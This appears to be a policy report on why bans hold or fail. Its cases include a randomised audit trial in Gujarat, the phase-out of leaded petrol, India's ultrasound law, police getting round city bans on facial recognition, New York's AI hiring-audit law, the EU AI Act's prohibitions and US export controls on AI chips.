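- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks.

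Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that were under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare the honesty of the two groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
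| Re-checked readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than the re-checks did, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

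The plants also responded to the new rules. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

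However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, shows how both results can be true. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that by about 43 milligrams per litre, a large improvement that would still leave the average plant far over the limit.

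The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that greatly exceeded the limits, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a punishment. The same reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

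The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution at the start of the second year, just when the pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay helped, although the researchers didn't randomise when it began. The new rules also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing altogether. Under both the old and new rules, about three in ten plants filed no report in the first year.

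### Targets that threaten officials' careers

The Gujarat trial changed auditors' incentives to tell the truth, but not the incentives of the regulator's own officials. China has tried to influence officials directly. In 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for different kinds of accident. Officials could be denied promotion if deaths exceeded a ceiling.

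Fisman and Wang examined these "death ceilings" in 2017 and found that reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and much more rarely just above it. As with the blue-sky days, a break that sharp suggests that officials changed the figures. A province with 104 deaths and a ceiling of 100, for example, can meet its target by leaving four deaths out of its report. Tighter safety late in the year might also explain some of the pattern.

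It is harder to say whether safety also improved. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that extended the incentive to city officials through the "no safety, no promotion" rules. Fisman and Wang's earlier study also linked these rules to lower death rates, especially at politically connected companies. So some of the improvement was probably real, but both studies rely on reported deaths, and neither can show how much of the decline came from hiding deaths. Hospital or insurance records might show this, if the same officials did not control them.

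In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to consider how a safety inspector would respond to them, and to expect some manipulation of the performance measures along with any real improvement. A government should therefore find a measurement its officials can't alter before it ties their careers to the result.

### How lead left petrol

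Refiners started adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1922 to raise its octane rating, or resistance to igniting too early in the engine. Lead from exhaust fumes damages children's brains and causes heart disease. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained tetraethyl lead, but drivers can no longer buy leaded petrol for road vehicles anywhere. The bans held even though the product was cheap, useful and sold in nearly every town in the world, so their success needs explaining.

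The US phase-out of leaded petrol worked partly because cars changed. It began in 1973, and new cars came with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Down To Earth's *World freed from toxic leaded petrol* explains that lead quickly ruined the converters, so the EPA required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel. Unleaded cost more, according to Michigan Public (2021), but a driver who filled a new car with leaded petrol to save money risked destroying an expensive part. Some drivers did it anyway, but each year more of the cars on the road needed unleaded fuel, and by the mid-1980s most petrol sold in the United States was unleaded.

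Refiners also no longer needed lead to reach the required octane, because refining had improved. The EPA noted this in its guidance for other countries, where it thought one of the main obstacles to removing lead was that policymakers were unsure about the alternatives and their cost.

Poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme and its partners began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the campaign gave technical advice, invested in refinery upgrades and dealt with resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Ghana's environment minister also credited public blood tests, which showed people how much lead they had absorbed. A participant quoted in Gizmodo's *The World Is Officially Free of Leaded Gasoline* said the campaign also addressed worries about the price of unleaded fuel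 and helped countries with leftover stocks. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, used up its supply in July 2021.

UNEP had an interest in presenting its own campaign as a success, and it may be wrong about some of the history. It says most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, but Britain did so only in 2000. Many governments seem to have banned it after most drivers had stopped needing it. That makes the bans less impressive as enforcement, but it is a good argument for making a substitute available first.

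The additive also came from very few producers. By 2010 the British company Innospec was thought to be the only one left (Evans, *Chemical firm Innospec admits bribing foreign officials*, 2010). A sole producer has a lot to lose from a ban, and Innospec bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying its product. The Serious Fraud Office's *Two More Guilty in Innospec Conspiracy Trial* (2014) states that the bribes significantly prolonged the sale of leaded fuel in Indonesia, although the country's government wanted to end it. But having only one producer also made the scheme easier to stop, because British and American prosecutors could pursue one company instead of thousands of petrol stations. A British court sentenced four former executives, three of them to prison, according to Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives*.

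Despite the success in phasing out leaded petrol, some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel (Ritchie, 2022, *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*). Small illegal sales could also go unnoticed in countries that rarely test their petrol. But a large illegal trade would be harder to hide, because it would need a supply of the additive and would leave lead in people's blood.

### Six conditions for a ban to hold

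These studies, and cases such as the bans on CFC-11 and golf courses, suggest six conditions that make a ban more likely to hold. Each condition affects what a violator or an official stands to gain or lose.

| Condition | Why it helps | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few sites or suppliers | Enforcement costs less and misses fewer violators | Comparison of cases only |
| An independent trace | Neither violators nor local officials can easily hide the activity | Before-and-after study of Chinese air monitors, which shows an effect on reporting |
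| An affordable lawful substitute | Breaking the ban gains the violator less | Comparison of cases only |
| Inspectors whom those who gain from the activity neither pay nor promote | Inspectors lose nothing by telling the truth | Randomised trial in Gujarat |
| Penalties that reach officials | Ignoring a violation becomes costly for the official | Comparison of Chinese provinces, which chose their own rules |
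| A definition that is hard to relabel | Violators can't make the activity look lawful | Comparison of cases only |

Only the condition about inspectors rests on a randomised experiment, and that experiment tested the effect of who paid the auditors, not who promoted them. The trial also gives some support to the need for an independent trace, because the re-checks gave the regulator readings that neither the plant nor its auditor controlled. The evidence on penalties for officials is weaker because the rules were not randomly assigned to provinces.

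Three of the conditions rest only on comparisons between cases, so other differences between the cases could explain the results. Leaded petrol had few suppliers, a good substitute and a clear definition, so its history can't show which mattered most. CFC-11 is somewhat better evidence that the substitute matters, because illegal use spread after the legal alternative became more expensive, while the country and the ban stayed the same. But China had also tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, which could help explain the spread.

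The next table applies the conditions to one ban that largely held, one that failed and one that partly worked.

| Condition | Lead in petrol | New golf courses in China | Cryptocurrency mining in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few sites or suppliers | Yes, few makers of the additive | Yes, several hundred sites | Only for large mines |
| Independent trace | Yes, in fuel and blood | Yes, in satellite images | Partly, since the hashrate doesn't show where miners are |
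| Affordable lawful substitute | Yes, after investment in refineries | Partly, since land without a golf course sold for less | Poor, since mining chips have no other use |
| Independent inspectors | Varied by country | No, counties profited from the land | Mostly no |
| Penalties that reach officials | Varied by country | Apparently seldom | Yes, but only for mines that somebody finds |
| Definition hard to relabel | Yes, a laboratory can test for lead | No, developers called them parks | Partly, since a mine can pass as a data centre until someone opens the machines |

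The table can't confirm that the six conditions are the right ones, because they come partly from these same cases. It does show why an assessor shouldn't just count how many of them a ban meets. The golf courses were few and anyone could see them in satellite images, but that made no difference while the counties responsible for stopping them were selling the land. By contrast, a good substitute can make up for weak inspection, since fewer people will want to break the ban.

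The assessor also has to check whether a condition will last, as the affordable substitute for CFC-11 did not.

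## Assessing bans on uses of AI

Most bans on AI so far are deployment bans, which prohibit using or offering an AI system for a stated purpose, such as picking a face out of a crowd. They leave the system itself on sale, whereas governments dealt with leaded petrol by getting rid of the additive.

A deployment ban is harder to enforce than a ban on a product. An inspector can check for leaded petrol by testing what comes out of the pump, but to enforce a deployment ban she has to find out what people did with software that many law-abiding offices also own. A violator doesn't need a secret factory, and one forbidden use may take him a few seconds. The only record may be a log on his own computer.

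Banning the tool itself would avoid these problems but would also take it away from everyone who uses it well, a choice India faced with ultrasound.

### Ultrasound in India

Doctors use ultrasound to check on a pregnancy, and the same scan can show the sex of the fetus. Many Indian families wanted sons, and some of them aborted girls. The state of Maharashtra banned prenatal sex determination in private clinics in 1988. A national law followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996, with fines, prison and the loss of medical licences as penalties, according to Ideas for India's *How does a ban on sex-selective abortions affect child health?*

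Scans remained legal, and so did abortion on grounds other than sex, so the offence can consist of a doctor telling the parents the sex of the fetus. A campaigner told The Quint that doctors may not write down the sex but can still hint at it. The parents asked for the information and the doctor took money for it, so neither is likely to go to the police.

A man told the same outlet that his illegal scan cost 50,000 rupees, while an ordinary one costs between 700 and 2,000. This is only one person's account, but the high price suggests that doctors see some risk in breaking the ban, since competition should otherwise have brought the price much closer to that of an ordinary scan. The ban probably deters some doctors, and the high price rewards those who break it.

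India also regulates ultrasound machines. Clinics must register them and fill in a form for every scan. Inspectors can check these records much more easily than they can find out whether a doctor hinted at the fetus's sex, and many prosecutions have been for missing registrations or badly kept forms. Even so, courts had convicted only a little over 200 people by the end of 2014. Prabhat Jha and his colleagues estimated in 2011 that Indian families had aborted at least 3.1 million female fetuses because of their sex in the 2000s. Even if all the convictions had dated from that decade, there would have been only one for about every 15,000 of these abortions.

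It would be easy to conclude from these figures that the ban did nothing. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, tested this with village and town data from the 1991 and 2001 censuses. Maharashtra already had its own ban, so it could serve as a comparison:

effect of the national ban = change in child sex ratio where the ban was new − change in Maharashtra

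They found that the ban had a significant positive effect on the number of girls relative to boys. According to a notice for a talk by Nandi at the Center for Global Development, a research institute, the ratio would have fallen by another 16 to 20 points (normally girls per 1,000 boys) without the law. The national ratio fell from 945 to 927 between the two censuses, so without the ban the fall might have been about twice as large. The Indian press thought the law had failed because the ratio fell, according to *Combating gender imbalance through legislation*, a summary of the research published by Ideas for India.

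The estimate depends on Maharashtra being a fair comparison. If doctors there became bolder in the 1990s for local reasons, the method would overstate the national ban's effect. However, Rastogi and Sharma also found in 2020 that India's bans had led to more female births, according to CEDA's *The perils of tackling skewed sex ratios*. They found that the bans also widened the gap in education between boys and girls, because some families neglected daughters they had not wanted.

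Researchers could detect these effects because sex selection changes the number of girls in a census. Like the air samples that revealed CFC-11, a census shows the rough scale of violations in a region but not who is responsible, and most uses of AI leave less evidence than that.

### Police departments that ask their neighbours

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. By 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had passed bans on police use, according to an industry association cited in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 of these laws and found early signs of problems.

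In May 2024 the Washington Post found that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other forces to run searches for them. San Francisco officers made at least five requests, to the police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. None produced a match. Austin officers made 13 requests to the police in the nearby town of Leander, and some led to arrests.

Leander's police had access to Clearview AI, a service that matches a photograph against images collected from the internet. Austin officers emailed one Leander officer, who ran the searches and usually emailed back the results. Clearview forbids customers to share their accounts, but this didn't stop the Leander police from passing on what they found.

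Austin's rules forbid city staff, with some exceptions, to use facial recognition or "information obtained" from it. The drafters had evidently anticipated this workaround. The wider definition made the requests harder to defend, but it didn't help anyone find them. The city said it had been unaware of the complaint and was investigating.

San Francisco's police admitted that the searches broke the ban but said the officers had acted without authorisation, according to SFist's *SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban* (2024). The department faced no consequences, and its spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, alleged that officers also sent other forces "be on the lookout" messages with a suspect's photograph to hint that they should run a search. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The messages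 alone can't show whether Boudin is right, because an honest request for help would look the same.

The figure of five came from a summary the police gave the city's board of supervisors. Because the police were counting their own violations, it is best read as a minimum. They later admitted to six breaches and blamed two officers for most of them, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

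Secure Justice, the advocacy group that filed the lawsuit, claims that the problem is more widespread. It says that in June 2023 it identified 42 technology programmes that the city had never approved, according to Government Technology's *Lawsuit says S.F. police violating facial recognition ban*. These are the claims of one side in a court case. But a lawsuit lets someone who doesn't answer to the police chief demand records from his department, which few other arrangements allow.

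That route may become narrower, because in October 2025 a city supervisor, Matt Dorsey, was seeking to change the law. He said in a press release to The Voice of San Francisco that lawsuits under the law had wasted hundreds of thousands of taxpayers' dollars and could enrich the advocates who devised it. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) defends the law as a success because supervisors now get a yearly report on new surveillance technology. Both could be right, since the yearly reports cover what the police choose to declare.

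### Live alerts in New Orleans

Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked for searches of particular photographs, while New Orleans police received alerts from a private network that searched for faces continuously.

Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property. In 2022 it added live facial recognition, which about 200 of the cameras now have. Software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of about 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). When the software found a possible match, it sent an alert to officers' phones. Project NOLA had no contract with the city, and officers signed up individually through an app, as Lagarde explained in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025).

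In 2022, New Orleans relaxed an earlier ban to let police use facial recognition within limits that did not allow live alerts from a private network. The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that police had been receiving such alerts. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, and police had not reported these uses to the city council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*.

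The lawful route had rarely helped detectives. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes an audit that found only one useful match from 19 requests. Officers who wanted faster results could use a free app all day, and nobody outside the department was checking who had installed it.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April, after the Post started asking questions. She said her officers would not get them until she knew they were clearly legal, but she also called the technology valuable and wanted the city to run its own system. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* reports that a council member proposed an ordinance that would let the police or a third party watch public spaces live and send automated alerts, though not for immigration enforcement.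 The council put off its decision in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and by December the proposal had stalled.

Despite the pause, the information could still reach the police in several ways. Lagarde told the American public radio network NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that he still ran searches for state and federal agencies. He said he also sent the city's police "unsolicited" tips, because he kept track of whom they were looking for. After he met Kirkpatrick in November, officers regained access to the cameras, though the live alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended*. In 2026 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, described documents that include an email from the same week, in which Lagarde told a detective he had reactivated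 her account. The documents also show officers using the network to trace suspects' earlier movements.

This shows that a ban on police use may cover little when a private group can do the surveillance, though it doesn't prove that live alerts to the city's police resumed. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game", because private surveillance may escape the legal limits on the police.

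New Orleans also had a problem that more inspectors would not solve, because the police, who can investigate when a business breaks a law, were breaking this one themselves, and their superintendent wanted it changed.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring software, called automated employment decision tools, unless an independent auditor checks it for race and sex bias every year and the employer posts the results. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

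For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for employers' audits and notices on behalf of a hypothetical applicant. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

A compliance rate of 5 per cent would be dreadful, but the study doesn't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer without hiring software has nothing to audit. Employers also have "near total discretion" under the law, in the words of Legal Reader, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. A company can decide that its software merely advises the recruiter and so needs no audit. The true rate is

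compliance rate = employers that posted an audit / employers that use a covered tool

The compliance rate would be 9 per cent if 200 of the 391 companies used a covered tool, and 90 per cent if 20 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which number is closer to the truth.

This makes the law unusually easy to evade, since an employer who skips the audit looks the same as one who has nothing to audit. Rejected applicants can't tell them apart either, so a city that relies on complaints will receive few. The first fine is at most $500, which is probably much less than an audit costs.

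In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and checked companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page from a vendor that may gain from stricter enforcement.

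If all 17 were real, the department's checks caught about 6 per cent of them. At that rate, even 60 clean inspections would prove almost nothing about compliance. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better checks would help with companies that admit to using a covered tool, but not with the others unless the city can also ask what software a company has bought.

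### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known list of deployment bans. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids AI systems that:

- manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- score people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified treatment
- predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them
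- build databases of faces by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- use people's bodies or faces to infer such things as their race, politics or sexual orientation
- identify people in public for the police in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack

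Since August 2025, a company that breaks these rules has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each government decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies, so the police may face smaller fines than a software company, or none.

Member states are mainly responsible for enforcement and had to name authorities by 2 August 2025. Denmark passed a law doing so in May, but many governments missed the deadline. Italy gave market surveillance to its cybersecurity agency in September. By the end of 2025, no authority had announced a fine under Article 5. It was too early to call the bans a failure, since large competition cases take years. But nobody could impose fines for the first six months, and in some countries it was unclear afterwards who would impose them.

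Some of the bans will also be much easier to check than others. An employer that infers its workers' emotions from webcam footage can keep the results to itself, and its staff may not know the software does this. A company that scrapes billions of photos of faces to sell a search service has to advertise to customers, so a regulator can at least find it.

Hungary soon tested the ban on real-time identification. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, whose exceptions don't include attending a march. But the police compared still images with a database, and the ban covers only real-time use. To prevent this kind of evasion, the AI Act counts "limited short delays" as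 real time, but it doesn't define how long they can be.

More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, by the organisers' count. The police said afterwards that they would not fine the participants, which left the legal question open. A Hungarian authority would have found it awkward to answer, because it would have had to forbid a use that its own parliament had just approved. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's court, but that is slow and the Commission often prefers to negotiate.

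From 2 December 2026 the EU also bans the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, as well as AI-made child sexual abuse material. This ban is in some ways easier to enforce than the others, because victims often find out when people share the images, and a regulator can test a public app by asking it for one. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after users had made it undress real people in photographs, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it, and several regulators had opened investigations. This suggests that pressure on a large firm can work quickly. When someone runs an image model on their own computer, however, there is no such company to block the request.

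### China's register

Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, China requires a security assessment for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and the company must register the service with the government before offering it to the public. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025.

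An app store can check whether a chatbot is on a register more easily than it can find out everything the chatbot will say. India similarly made clinics register their ultrasound machines. The Chinese rules don't apply to companies that use generative AI only internally, so the register covers the part of the industry that the regulator can see anyway.

In April 2025 the regulator began a three-month enforcement campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included unregistered services and apps that undress people in photographs. By June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content.

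Those products outnumber the registered services by about ten to one, but many were probably small apps built on somebody else's model, and the regulator acted against them for various reasons, so the ratio doesn't mean that nine in ten Chinese AI services were illegal. The number of products comes from the body that ran the campaign, and it doesn't show how many came back under new names. Someone could check this by searching the app stores for the same functions several months later. A few large companies run most of China's app stores and social networks, so the regulator can at least repeat such a campaign easily.

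### Bans that nobody has to monitor

These cases might just be the ones that attracted journalists. But a broader survey suggests that weak detection is common, at least in the wording of the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidelines and draft bills in places including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan, but not the United States or China. Of the 127 prohibitions it identifies, 56 per cent don't specify who would notice a breach.

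Over half of the remaining bans leave the regulated party to monitor itself. Only 14 per cent of the remaining bans, or about eight of the full 127, identify another monitor. Absolute prohibitions, the strictest bans, do worst, as 27 of the 39 specify no means of detection.

Schwab and colleagues recorded what the texts provide for, not whether anyone detects violations in practice. Laws against burglary don't usually say who will detect it either. They point out that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal laws, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, and in ethics charters, which rely on reputation. Relying on complaints works for burglary because the householder comes home and calls the police. It also works for a shared intimate image, but it is much less likely to work for a job applicant rejected by software or a pedestrian whose face matched a list.

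Of the prohibitions in the survey, 90 concern uses and only 24 concern capabilities, meaning what a system is able to do. In principle, bans on capabilities are better, because a regulator can test for a forbidden capability before a product goes on sale, whereas a ban on a use is broken only when somebody misuses the product. However, only a fifth of the capability bans are legally binding, compared with about half of the bans on uses, and none of the prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

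### Which deployment bans look enforceable

The six conditions that make a ban more likely to hold give very different results depending on who uses the AI system.

| Condition | Public product of a large firm | Internal or police use | Freely downloadable model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few sites or suppliers | Yes, a few firms and app stores | Many users, but sometimes few vendors | No, anyone with a suitable computer can run one |
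| Independent trace | Often, since outsiders can test the product | Seldom, since the user keeps the records | Only if the user shares the results |
| Affordable lawful substitute | Usually, since the firm can sell the product without the forbidden function | Varies, and the lawful route may be slower | Varies with the use |
| Independent inspectors | Possible, even without the firm's consent | Rare, and the police may have to investigate themselves | Possible for websites that distribute it, not for home users |
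| Penalties that reach officials | Varies by country | Weak in San Francisco | Varies by country |
| Definition hard to relabel | Yes for intimate images, less so for manipulation | Often no, since a search can become a tip | Yes for some images, but this doesn't reveal who made them |

Bans look easiest to enforce on the public products of large firms. Suppose a firm with a turnover of $100 billion could earn an extra $50 million a year from a function that Article 5 forbids. The maximum fine would be $7 billion, so breaking the ban would lose money on average if the yearly chance of that fine were above about 0.7 per cent. Anyone with an account can test the product and send the results to a regulator, so a breach is likely to be discovered. A fine is less likely, because the regulator has to be willing to impose it and a firm of that size can lobby and appeal. Bans on vaguely defined harms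 are also harder to enforce against such a firm, since its lawyers can argue for years over whether a chatbot manipulated someone.

The same calculation came out differently for a police officer in San Francisco, because a search might solve a case and the department faced no penalty when the searches were discovered. Without a penalty, a higher chance of discovery deters nobody. A city that wants officers to obey its ban therefore has to make them expect consequences, such as discipline or the exclusion of the evidence from court. Excluding evidence would also give defence lawyers a reason to look for violations. Prosecutors in many places don't have to tell defendants that software identified them, as Biometric Update notes in its account of the Washington Post's findings, so the people with the most reason to complain often don't know that they could.

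Vendors could provide a better trace. Clearview or Project NOLA could log every search, with the officer's name and case number, and send the log to a body outside the police. Lagarde says he already asks for case numbers and plans to publish how many requests he gets from each agency. An inspector could then compare his figures with what the police declare. New York could also ask companies that sell hiring software for customer lists, which would show how many employers have software to audit. These records are less independent than air samples, because vendors want to keep their customers, but an officer can't delete them.

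Bans on private uses of freely downloadable models look the least enforceable, because once people have copied a model, the developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it. Regulators can still act against websites that offer forbidden tools and people who share the results. India's experience suggests that even a ban with very few convictions can prevent some violations, but Indian doctors have licences to lose and need patients to find them, unlike someone making images alone at home.

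## Assessing export bans on AI chips

Nobody can take back an AI model once people have copied it, but every chip that runs it has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's access to the most powerful chips, partly because they could help China's armed forces.

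Because the ban is American, a company in Shanghai that buys a smuggled Nvidia server may not be breaking Chinese law, unless someone evaded Chinese customs. Chinese police who leave the company alone are not tolerating a breach of their own country's rules, as they would be if they ignored a cryptocurrency mine. The conduct of officials in Washington matters most, but officials in transit countries such as Malaysia and Singapore matter too.

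### What American law forbids

Strictly speaking, the United States requires a licence for these exports rather than banning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides on applications. For some chips it applies a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban because the applicant has to persuade BIS to make an exception. For others it decides case by case.

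BIS ranks chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 to case-by-case review, as long as their memory was also below a certain speed. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. AMD's rival MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to include products that American firms already sold.

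The exporter may send China at most half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample to confirm the chips' performance, but testing does not stop a buyer from passing the chips on.

In November 2026 the United States tightened other parts of the ban. The table shows the main rules since 19 November. Its last two rows draw on The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

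| Export | American rule |
| --- | --- |
| H200 or similar chips from the United States to China | Licence, decided case by case |
| More powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, decided case by case, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States |
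| Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese-owned company remote access to more than 12 million TPP | Licence, decided case by case |

The last row covers remote access, which used to be a mostly lawful way round the ban. A Chinese developer could rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet without importing anything. Many people thought BIS lacked the power to regulate this, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule instead restricts the supply of chips to data centres that offer such access. Its threshold equals the combined computing power of about 760 H200s.

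### China's unwritten import ban

While the United States was allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying them. In December 2025 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted, and considered requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By May the United States had approved ten buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but the companies held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). The Chinese government wanted to support domestic chipmakers, and reportedly also worried that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff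 on them.

In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why.

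The figure of 600,000 is somewhat uncertain. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in other quarters, or may not have counted them as sold.

Beijing seems to have done all this through meetings, guidance and withheld approvals, without publishing a prohibition. This is the reverse of a tolerated ban, because Chinese companies are formally allowed to buy the chips but mostly cannot get them. The restriction is easy to apply because the main buyers are a few large companies that need the government's goodwill, and big lawful shipments have to pass through customs.

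### Smuggling and lawful access

Chinese companies have used American chips that were smuggled, bought under license or rented. Only some of this use broke American law, though reports often treat it all as one problem. The figures also cover different periods, so a total would be meaningless.

| How Chinese companies get access | Position in American law | Best available figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
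| Licensed purchases | Lawful | Nearly 900,000 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026, not all delivered |
| Purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad | Licence required since November 2023, but the rule seemed unclear for a year | Hundreds of thousands |
| Renting chips abroad | Mostly lawful until 19 November 2026 | No reliable count |
| Smuggling into China | Illegal | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 |

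The first figure comes from licensing data that a congressional committee released, as reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

The second row results from a confusing announcement. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule it had inherited. Some sellers thought this also freed them to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. A year later BIS confirmed that the older requirement for those companies had remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips comes from a single industry source in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). These exports may have been illegal, but many of the sellers,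 unlike smugglers, probably believed they were legal.

Some past rentals may have been illegal too. BIS now says that its older rules always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese-owned company used more than half the computing power. It advises companies that read the rules more narrowly to report themselves, as Holland & Knight explain.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the smuggling estimate in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They based it on indirect evidence, such as reported cases, and their median was 140,000 chips. The wide range is reasonable, given how little anyone outside the trade knows about it.

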